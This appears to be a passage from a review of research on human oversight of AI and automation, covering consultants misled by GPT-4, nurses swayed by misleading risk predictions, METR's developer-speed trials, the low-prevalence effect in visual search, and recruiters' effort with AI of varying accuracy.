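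The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultant needed, but remarks in the interviews changed what the figures meant. As an invented example, suppose the spreadsheet shows that the children's brand grew fastest last year, but a manager mentions that most of this growth came from a school-uniform contract that has since ended. Anyone who relies on the figures alone will recommend the wrong brand.

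The classifier in the hospital example lacked information, but GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews. The consultants had the same documents and only had to read them better. They had also just practised on a baseline task about the same company, which used the same kinds of documents and asked which sales channel to develop.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
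|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness and coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The share of wrong recommendations rose from 15.5% without AI to 29.4% with GPT-4 and 40% with GPT-4 and the overview. According to the paper's abstract, AI users were "19% less likely" to be right, but the gap is 19 percentage points, which makes them about 23% less likely.

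Most AI users still got the right answer. We can roughly estimate how many were misled by assuming that GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and that everyone who didn't simply adopt its answer did as well as the control group. On those assumptions, about one in six consultants with GPT-4 adopted its answer, as did about three in ten of those who had also received the overview.

The graders, who scored each note for persuasiveness and coherence without knowing which brand was right, preferred the notes of AI users, even those with the wrong recommendation. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, notes scored 5.3 on average without AI and about 7 with it. Only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but it appears in both AI groups. Right recommendations written without AI scored only 6.0, so a chief executive who went by the quality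 of the argument would have preferred a wrong note written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. A manager reviewing a junior consultant's work would make the same mistake by taking a well-argued note as a sign of careful analysis.

### Better prompting and worse answers

The overview raised quality on the shoe tasks by less than 0.2 points (*p* = 0.014). On the business case, consultants who received it were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those with GPT-4 alone. That difference is significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.08), and its margin of error runs from roughly zero to about 22 points. The evidence that GPT-4 misled people is much stronger than the evidence that the overview lowered their accuracy further.

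If the overview did do harm, it may be because teaching people how to get good results from GPT-4 made them trust it more. Someone who can get a polished note out of a chatbot may see less need to go back to the interviews. Consultants with the overview spent almost five minutes less on the case than those with GPT-4 alone, a clearer difference than the one in correct answers (*p* = 0.02). Knowing how to write a prompt doesn't mean knowing where the model fails. Training focused on the model's failures might work differently, but the researchers didn't try it.

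### Did the consultants misjudge the AI?

The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer, so one who knew it would fail on this case could have done as well as the control group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants could not tell which tasks GPT-4 could handle and relied on it too much.

This is likely but not proven, because nobody asked the consultants what they thought GPT-4 could do with such a case. The survey beforehand asked how familiar they were with chatbots, how often they used ChatGPT and how much of their work AI already did. Controlling for their answers hardly changes the estimated harm, as expected with random groups, but this doesn't show whether experienced users were harder to mislead. Some consultants may have known that GPT-4 could be wrong and decided not to check, after several hours of tasks and with permission to finish early. They could easily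 have been asked to predict how well it would do. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues had people predict before each demonstration whether the AI would succeed, and paid them 10 cents for each correct prediction.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, but each consultant saw only one set. The experiment therefore didn't require anyone to distinguish tasks GPT-4 could do from tasks it couldn't, as consultants have to do several times a day.

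Graders also judged the two sets differently, because the business case has a correct answer and no shoe proposal is simply right or wrong. The only thing they assessed in both sets was how good the writing and argument seemed, and AI helped with that both times. A consultant's account of the footwear market may have contained errors that no grader was looking for. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar contrast, with larger gains from AI in creating content than in making decisions. So the frontier in this study may partly separate work that people judge by impression from work that they can check.

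The study used only one business case, which the researchers had pretested to make sure that GPT-4 would fail. The 19-point loss therefore estimates the damage when a model gives a plausible wrong answer, but not how often that happens in consulting. The researchers also did not mention the jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail in their preregistered plan. They acknowledge that having only one such task is a limitation, and that the participants were early in their careers, so more senior managers might react differently.

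The pretests suggest that the frontier is hard to see. Even working with senior BCG staff, the researchers had to revise both sets of tasks several times before each was on the intended side. If people looking for GPT-4's limits had to find them by trial and error, a junior consultant with an hour to write a note could hardly have known them in advance.

### Where the frontier is now

The consultants used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, so the study's findings about where the frontier lies are out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, concludes that the best AI systems have broadly overtaken human experts on bounded, well-specified tasks whose results people can evaluate. The Kleding case fits that description, and a current model might well solve it.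 No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model.

The same review finds that the frontier is still jagged, with people still better at long-horizon reliability, genuine novelty and calibration, among other things. Calibration matters most here, because a model that flagged its recommendation as doubtful could have prompted the consultants to recheck the interviews.

The experiment's evidence about people is less dated than its evidence about the model. Consultants gave up a right answer that most of them would have found alone, on a kind of task they had practised that day. It is uncertain whether they would do so today. They have had three more years of experience with chatbots, but the models' mistakes may also have become harder to spot.

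### Nurses and a red bar

In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 gave a whole argument that a busy reader might find convincing, but an AI can also mislead people with a single number. In 2025, the engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published a study of an early-warning tool for hospital patients, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each looked at ten historical intensive care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others.

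The tool came in four versions. One gave no AI help. Another showed the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. A third marked the data relevant to the patient's condition. The last did both. The researchers chose cases on which the AI's predictions ranged from good to mediocre to badly misleading.

With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the scale compares participants with how well they told emergencies from other patients on their own. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, a gap of 3 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 4.8 points. A fall of 100% closes it, so that they are equally worried about both groups, and a fall of 120% means that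 they worry more about the patients who are fine. (The ratings are only an illustration.)

The misleading predictions were for cases that participants handled easily without AI. The algorithm did poorly on some routine patients, and people did worse on difficult ones, so in principle each could have compensated for the other. But when the prediction was wrong about a routine patient, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

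In the jacket and laptop study, by contrast, people noticed nearly all the classifier's mistakes on easy sentences, but those mistakes were obvious at a glance. Even a routine patient case requires reading a chart and judging several measurements at once. Participants in Morey and colleagues' study also rated their concern on a scale instead of answering yes or no, so a prediction could raise or lower their concern without their deciding to accept it. Morey and colleagues think something like this happened. They report that participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong, and they attribute the errors to a change in how participants thought about the patients, not to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

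The annotations made little difference when participants also saw a prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says it "roundly overwhelmed" the effect of the annotations. It is unclear how much of the influence came from the prediction and how much from its appearance, because no participant saw the same percentage displayed less prominently.

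### Why the average looks good

A hospital that tested the tool on ordinary patients would probably be pleased with it. At the middle of each range, an accurate prediction brings a gain of 60% and a misleading one a loss of 108%. If 95 predictions in 100 are accurate and five are misleading, the average gain is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108, or about 52%. The average would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were misleading. Yet for one patient in 20, the nurses would be unable to tell an emergency from a stable patient, or would be more worried about the stable one.

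Morey and colleagues object to average scores for this reason. They propose testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each group separately. The argument is sound, but the example assumes that a misleading prediction does the same harm whether one in 20 predictions is misleading or one in two. A nurse who has seen the tool work well a hundred times might trust its next prediction even more than these students did.

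The study's main weakness is that it had only ten patients, despite its 462 participants. The many ratings make it fairly certain how people responded to those ten cases, but much less certain how they would respond to others. Most participants were undergraduates with varying clinical experience, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff would do better. Participants also never learned the patients' outcomes. A nurse on a ward sees her patients again and can examine them or ask a colleague. Over several months, she might discover that the tool is unreliable for a certain kind of patient.

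On real wards, an early-warning tool can help. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a study of CONCERN, a system that alerts staff to patients who are getting worse. It shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by 7.5%. Patients it monitored were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. These results don't conflict with the Ohio State study, because they are averages over all patients, and a tool can improve an average while misleading nurses about a few patients. But a laboratory study that deliberately includes bad predictions can't show whether a tool does more good than harm.

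Nurses in the United States have reason to be suspicious of such tools. According to Scientific American, many hospitals adopted a sepsis-prediction algorithm from Epic, a health-records software company, and later evaluations found it much less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that a second version performs better. Even if the dispute over accuracy were settled, a nurse would still need to know which patients the algorithm tends to miss.

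### Developers who thought they were faster

The consulting and nursing studies infer people's beliefs about AI from what they did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked people for those beliefs directly and compared them with measurements. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years each. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from their own work. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

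Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The margin of error for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what they believed.

These programmers were judging how much time AI saved, not whether its answers were right, but the two are connected. AI was optional here too, so a programmer who knew exactly when it would help could have avoided any slowdown by using it only then. The slowdown means the programmers either misjudged when AI would save time or accepted slower work for some other benefit, such as less effort. Since they thought they were faster, misjudgement must be at least part of the explanation.

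Experience with the tools corrected this belief by only four points over the study. Programmers can see many of an AI's errors, but they do each task only once, so they can't see how long it would have taken without AI.

Sixteen people are a small sample, and experts working in code they know well are probably among those whom AI helps least, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general in 2025. The gap between belief and measurement may matter beyond this trial, since most estimates of how much AI helps at work come from asking the people who use it. In discussing its own later survey of how much speed and value people gain from AI, METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

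### What happened when METR repeated the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers had moved on to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out longer tasks on their own. METR (2026) published these estimates in February 2026:

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Margin of error |
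|---|---|---|
| Original programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR believes programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

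The study became harder to run because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Some also found it hard to report their time because they worked on other things while an agent ran.

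METR concludes that programmers mostly held back tasks on which AI helps a great deal, so the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. This inference is reasonable, though the trial can't confirm it because nobody timed the tasks that were held back. It assumes that programmers know which tasks AI helps with a great deal. They misjudged the average effect by almost 40 percentage points in the first trial, but people who overestimate AI's help on every task can still be right about where it helps more, and a difference as large as two hours versus 20 would be hard to imagine by mistake.

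The largest body of data from 2026 comes from software that records what programming teams do. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams that the company Faros AI had assembled by May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains in output from AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) all grew several times faster than output.

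These figures don't show that AI does more harm than good, because a rare problem can grow quickly and still be rare. If a team makes 20% more changes while its incidents rise from one in 1,000 changes to two, it may well be better off. The figures also don't include a comparison with similar teams that worked without AI, and they are older than the models of autumn 2026. But they suggest why a developer might overestimate how much AI helps her. She sees her own work go faster, while a colleague may spend longer reviewing it and another may deal with the bug weeks later. In the 2025 DORA survey of people who work in software, most respondents felt that AI had made them more productive. According to *Vibe Coding*, data from Faros AI for the same period showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code.

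## Laboratory monitors who miss rare failures of a reliable system

Someone who has learned where an AI tends to fail still needs vigilance, the sustained attention required to catch an occasional error. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied vigilance in 40 people who worked in a simulated cockpit for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered with a joystick, managed the fuel and supervised an automatic routine that monitored temperature and pressure gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the routine usually corrected it. When it didn't, the participant had to notice and press a key.

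Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, which reports a study of 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and a malfunction that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds. For half of the participants, the routine caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told everyone that the routine was imperfect but instructed them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

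In the first block, the two groups did about equally well. From the second block on, people with the alternating routine caught more of its failures, and their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block. The rate for people with the constant routine stayed low. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still trailed the other. In the 1993 paper, the gap opened after about 20 minutes. The gap disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges, because they caught failures very well whether or not the reliability varied.

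Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the missed failures to "complacency" and explain it with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter confirms that view until they stop questioning it. A routine that behaves the same way in every block encourages this, unlike one that keeps changing. The frequency of failures can't explain the difference, since both groups faced an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block.

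However, people whose routine always caught 14 malfunctions did no worse than people whose routine always caught 9. Each of these subgroups had only six people, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. The experiment shows that steady reliability harms vigilance, but it does not show that high reliability does. Evidence on the effect of rare failures comes from a different kind of experiment.

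### Rare targets

In a visual search task, people look at a crowded picture and say whether it contains a target, such as a tool among toys and clothes. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied the target's prevalence, the share of pictures that contain one. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For someone who checks an AI's answers, the targets are errors, which become rarer as the AI becomes more accurate.

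The effect seems to grow when targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

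*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in classic vigilance tasks soon disappear, whereas a medical scan stays in view until the reader moves on. An AI's written answer also stays in view, so a momentary lapse doesn't explain a missed error the way it can for someone watching gauges. The user has either stopped looking too soon or looked at the error and accepted it.

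### Threshold, early stopping or wandering mind

Most researchers explain the effect as a change in the searcher's threshold, or "criterion", which also shifted in the 2006 studies of detection aids. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent". People's ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Larger studies found smaller shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high. Radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from novices.

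A shift like this can be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's errors look more suspicious to a user than its correct answers by two standard deviations on average, with some overlap between them. If half the answers are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting her threshold for questioning an answer midway between the two averages, where she catches 84% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes with a much higher threshold, which catches only 10% of the errors. Lowering it would make her question many more correct answers than it would catch errors. But this calculation treats a missed error and a needless query as equally bad. If a missed error is 99 times worse, the midway threshold is still the best one.

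The shift was also larger in studies that gave people feedback on each answer, probably because people learn from a long run of confirmed "absent" answers how rare targets are. Few AI users get such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues' warning that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for ordinary work applies to them too.

Another explanation is that people stop searching too early. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to find a tool among other objects and found that their responses were speeding up just before they missed one. Half of the participants could press a key to change their previous answer. The miss rates were these:

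| Share of pictures with a tool | Misses, no chance to correct | Misses after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often saw the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Their study had only ten people per group, however, so the remaining rise in misses from 4% to 10% could still be a real effect. Making people search longer doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

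The newest explanation for missing rare targets is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little to the prediction of misses once mind wandering was included.

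Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains everything, and their response times support this caution, since rarity made people quicker to answer "absent" but wandering made them slower. The crucial data are also limited, because the low-prevalence group had only about 36 trials per person that both contained a target and ended with the question. The three explanations can all be partly true, and each suggests a different remedy. A user whose threshold is too high needs to know how much harm a missed error can do, one who stops too early needs a chance to correct herself, and one whose mind wanders needs a less monotonous job.

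### Twenty missed errors or fourteen

Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and its user catches 80% of the errors. The developers replace it with one that is wrong on 2%. The user now meets an error once in 50 cases instead of once in ten, and she catches only 30% of them. (The numbers are only an illustration.) For 1,000 cases, the results are these:

| | Old AI | Better AI | Better AI, if she stayed as vigilant |
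|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 80 | 6 | 16 |
| Errors she misses | 20 | 14 | 4 |

The AI makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get past the user falls by only 30%. If she corrects every error she catches and never changes a right answer to a wrong one, the team's accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.6%, while the AI's own accuracy rises from 90% to 98%.

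To see when a better AI would make the team worse, let *e* be the AI's error rate and *c* the share of errors the user catches. The share of cases with a missed error is *e*(1 − *c*). The new AI (*e*₂, *c*₂) leaves as many missed errors as the old one (*e*₁, *c*₁) when *e*₂(1 − *c*₂) = *e*₁(1 − *c*₁), which gives a break-even catch rate of

*c*₂ = 1 − (*e*₁/*e*₂)(1 − *c*₁).

In the example this is 1 − 5 × 0.2, or zero. The user could stop checking altogether and miss 20 errors, exactly as many as before. But the better AI has only just reached that point, and smaller improvements need much more vigilance to pay off:

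| Error rate of the new AI | Catch rate needed to break even | Missed errors per 1,000 cases if she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75% | 56 |
| 4% | 50% | 28 |
| 3% | 33% | 21 |
| 2% | 0% | 14 |

If her catch rate drops to 30%, the team will do worse than before with any new AI that errs on more than about 2.9% of cases. An upgrade is therefore risky when it makes the AI good enough for her to relax but not good enough to work without her.

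Catch rates don't fall this steeply in the search experiments. In Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected group, the catch rate fell from 81% to 69% when targets went from 10% to 2% of pictures, so misses per 1,000 pictures fell from 19 to about 6. Wolfe and colleagues' figures imply a fall from 35 to 3. Rarity alone made any given target more likely to be missed in these studies, but total misses still fell because there were fewer targets.

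### Catching the errors of current AI

People who check an AI might do worse than people who search unaided, because the AI has already given them an answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

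The same asymmetry appears with recent language models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI's help improved people's performance on questions it answered correctly, but not meaningfully on questions it got wrong. On these difficult questions, seeing the AI's output directly led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not.

Errors by AI agents can be harder to spot because the result looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with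 large consequences. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

None of these studies isolates the effect of rarity. The suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong on 30% of the later cases, and the AI in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in this analysis. Anthis and colleagues varied how often their diagram AI failed, but measured how much people would pay to use it rather than how many failures people caught. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which different groups check the same current AI with errors on, say, 10%, 2% and 0.5% of cases.

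### Planted errors and other remedies

Planting extra targets is the remedy with the best evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven countermeasures in 2007 and only one worked. They inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more rare targets in the ordinary trials, but also raised more false alarms.

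Becker and colleagues scattered the planted trials among the ordinary ones instead of grouping them in bursts. In their first experiment, 102 students did 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which had a target, plus 50 planted trials with feedback. Both scattering and bursts improved detection without increasing false alarms. In two later experiments, which planted 50 trials among 150, the catch rate on ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other. Feedback raised accuracy, but the planted trials helped even without it, so much of the benefit probably came from making targets seem more common.

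The main limitation is that people got better only at finding what the researchers planted. When participants searched for the letters T and O but every planted trial showed the same letter, they did not find more of the other letter. An organisation that plants errors in an AI's work would therefore need to know what the AI's errors look like. It can copy last year's errors, but a new version of the AI may make different ones, which users are least prepared for.

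Planting errors also takes time. In three of the four experiments, people took longer to decide that a target was absent, about 8% longer in the first. If the user in the example checked one planted error for every three real cases, she would have 333 extra cases to check per 1,000 real ones. If her catch rate rose by six percentage points, she would catch about one more of the 20 real errors. She might gain more, because her catch rate is much lower than the students' was, but with that much extra work, planting makes sense only where a missed error has very serious consequences.

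Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and immediately tells screeners when they find one. It is mainly meant for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used it had higher detection rates than those that didn't. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

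Varying the automation's reliability worked well in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, but outside the laboratory the extra failures would be real. Suppose a routine always misses 2 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, and a designer makes it miss 7 in every other block to keep its operators alert. The operators now face an average of 4.5 failures per block. If they catch 80% of these, 0.9 get through, which is an improvement only if they would have caught fewer than 55% of the original two. Planted errors keep people alert in much the same way, and the organisation can remove them before they do any damage.

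Operators can also take the task back from time to time. In the other experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three cockpit tasks for ten minutes, returned it to the participant for ten minutes, and repeated the cycle four times. People were no worse at a task after getting it back. Automating a task also helped them with the others, although this benefit shrank with practice. The experiment didn't test whether doing a task by hand makes people better at catching the automation's failures. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions earlier research in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who only watched it. While operators have the task back, though, they are doing work that the machine usually does better.

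Adding a second checker may not reduce misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but in one condition with 10% prevalence it increased them. Individuals there missed more than half of the targets, so the majority tended to be wrong. If each of nine people independently misses 55% of errors, a majority vote misses 62%. Sending a case for review when any one person objects would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

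### When checking less is the right choice

A user who checks a reliable AI less is not necessarily careless. Suppose that checking a case takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and that each missed error takes 30 minutes to put right later. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The minutes spent on 1,000 cases are then:

| | Checks everything | Checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong on 10% of cases | 1,000 + 20 × 30 = 1,600 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 |
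| AI wrong on 2% of cases | 1,000 + 4 × 30 = 1,120 | 20 × 30 = 600 |

She should check the first AI's output but not the second's. A one-minute check saves time on average only if the error rate exceeds 1/(0.8 × 30), or about 4%. If she switches from the first AI to the second and stops checking, she still misses 20 errors but saves 1,000 minutes. Someone who counted only missed errors would see no benefit from the better AI. The clerk with the receipts follows the same kind of rule.

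The argument depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does. If each one wastes 100 minutes, checking the better AI is worthwhile again, because the total is 1,400 minutes with checking and 2,000 without. In many jobs, the harm falls on somebody else. A nurse who skips a check saves her own time, but the patient suffers if the AI was wrong, so a choice that is rational for her can still be bad for the hospital.

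Checking less is also rational only if people use the saved attention for something useful. In the 1992 experiment, the people who missed more of the routine's failures did no better at steering or fuel management than the others, so they seem to have become less vigilant without any benefit. With only 24 participants, a small benefit could have gone undetected. The experiment also doesn't show whether recruiters and programmers who check less use the time better.

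A user who stops checking also can no longer tell whether the AI is still reliable. Strauch describes a similar difficulty from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and it is if the operator has to watch everything. Checking a random tenth of the cases is more manageable. In the example, that takes 100 minutes per 1,000 cases, and the user would expect to catch one or two errors if the AI's error rate is still 2%, but eight if it has gone back up to 10%.

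## Recruiters and programmers who check less as the AI improves

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the consulting experiment, tested whether professionals pay less attention when they know their AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing website. Each had at least a year of recruiting experience and decided which of 44 applicants for a software job to invite for an interview.

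The recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths, so he knew the right answer for each one. He paid the recruiters their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, with one that was right about 85% of the time, or with a "perfect" one that always gave the right answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and Dell'Acqua told those using the two imperfect AIs that the mistakes were on close calls. The recruiters first assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI, with feedback on each. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

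| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10 that counts confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

(The AI columns add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.)

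Recruiters with the weaker AI did slightly better than those with the stronger one. They were one percentage point more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference was larger on the ten-point score, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones, but it was still only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06).

The group with the 85% AI did about two points better than the group without AI, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular version of the result from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI make worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The data don't support the comparison with no AI.

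### Why better advice could lower accuracy

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model of effort. A candidate is either good or not, and the recruiter starts with a probability *p* that he is good. The AI sends a signal *s* between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for others. A parameter *a* sets its precision, from a useless signal at *a* = 1 to a perfect one as *a* grows without limit. After seeing the signal, the recruiter believes that the candidate is good with probability

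*s*ᵃ⁻¹*p* / [*s*ᵃ⁻¹*p* + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)].

A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Studying the application properly always leads to the right decision, but the effort reduces her payoff by *C*. She therefore studies it only when she puts the probability that the applicant is suitable between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise goes along with the AI. When the AI becomes more precise, she is sure enough to go along with it in more cases. She is less likely to be wrong in each one, but because there are more of them, her total mistakes can rise for a while as the AI improves.

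With half the candidates good and an effort cost of 0.1, the model gives these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Applications she studies herself | Right decisions | Her payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The recruiter's decisions are least accurate when the AI's accuracy is in the middle of the range, but she still gains from every improvement in the AI because she saves effort. An employer who cares only about right decisions would prefer the 75% AI to the 85% one. Distrust also improves accuracy in this model, because a recruiter who underrates the AI studies more applications and always gets those right.

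That last result shows how much the conclusions depend on the assumption that effort makes people infallible. The recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own. Dell'Acqua argues that the tension remains if effort merely improves accuracy, and that it matters most where workers have information the AI lacks. If a recruiter has no such information, extra effort can only make her disagree with a more accurate AI.

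### Did the recruiters fall asleep?

The recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, and opened about as many sections. The weaker AI made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer per application than they would have alone, though this effect shrank from 12 seconds in the first 16 applications to 8 in the last 16.

The recruiters with the 85% AI also followed it too little. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. With only two possible decisions, the estimates above imply roughly how the disagreements turned out:

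| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the AI | 25 | 15 |
| Cases where the recruiter disagreed | 47 | 26 |
| Mistakes the recruiter corrected | 24 | 8 |
| Right answers the recruiter overruled | 23 | 18 |

Correcting 24 mistakes out of 25 is surprising for people who get more than a quarter of applications wrong on their own. Perhaps the weaker AI failed mostly on applications that recruiters find easy. Dell'Acqua built both AIs from algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written in an earlier study to predict maths ability. The best algorithm became the 85% AI, and a blend of two middling ones became the 75% AI. The two AIs may have had quite different error boundaries, which would affect the recruiters' results even if everybody stayed equally alert.

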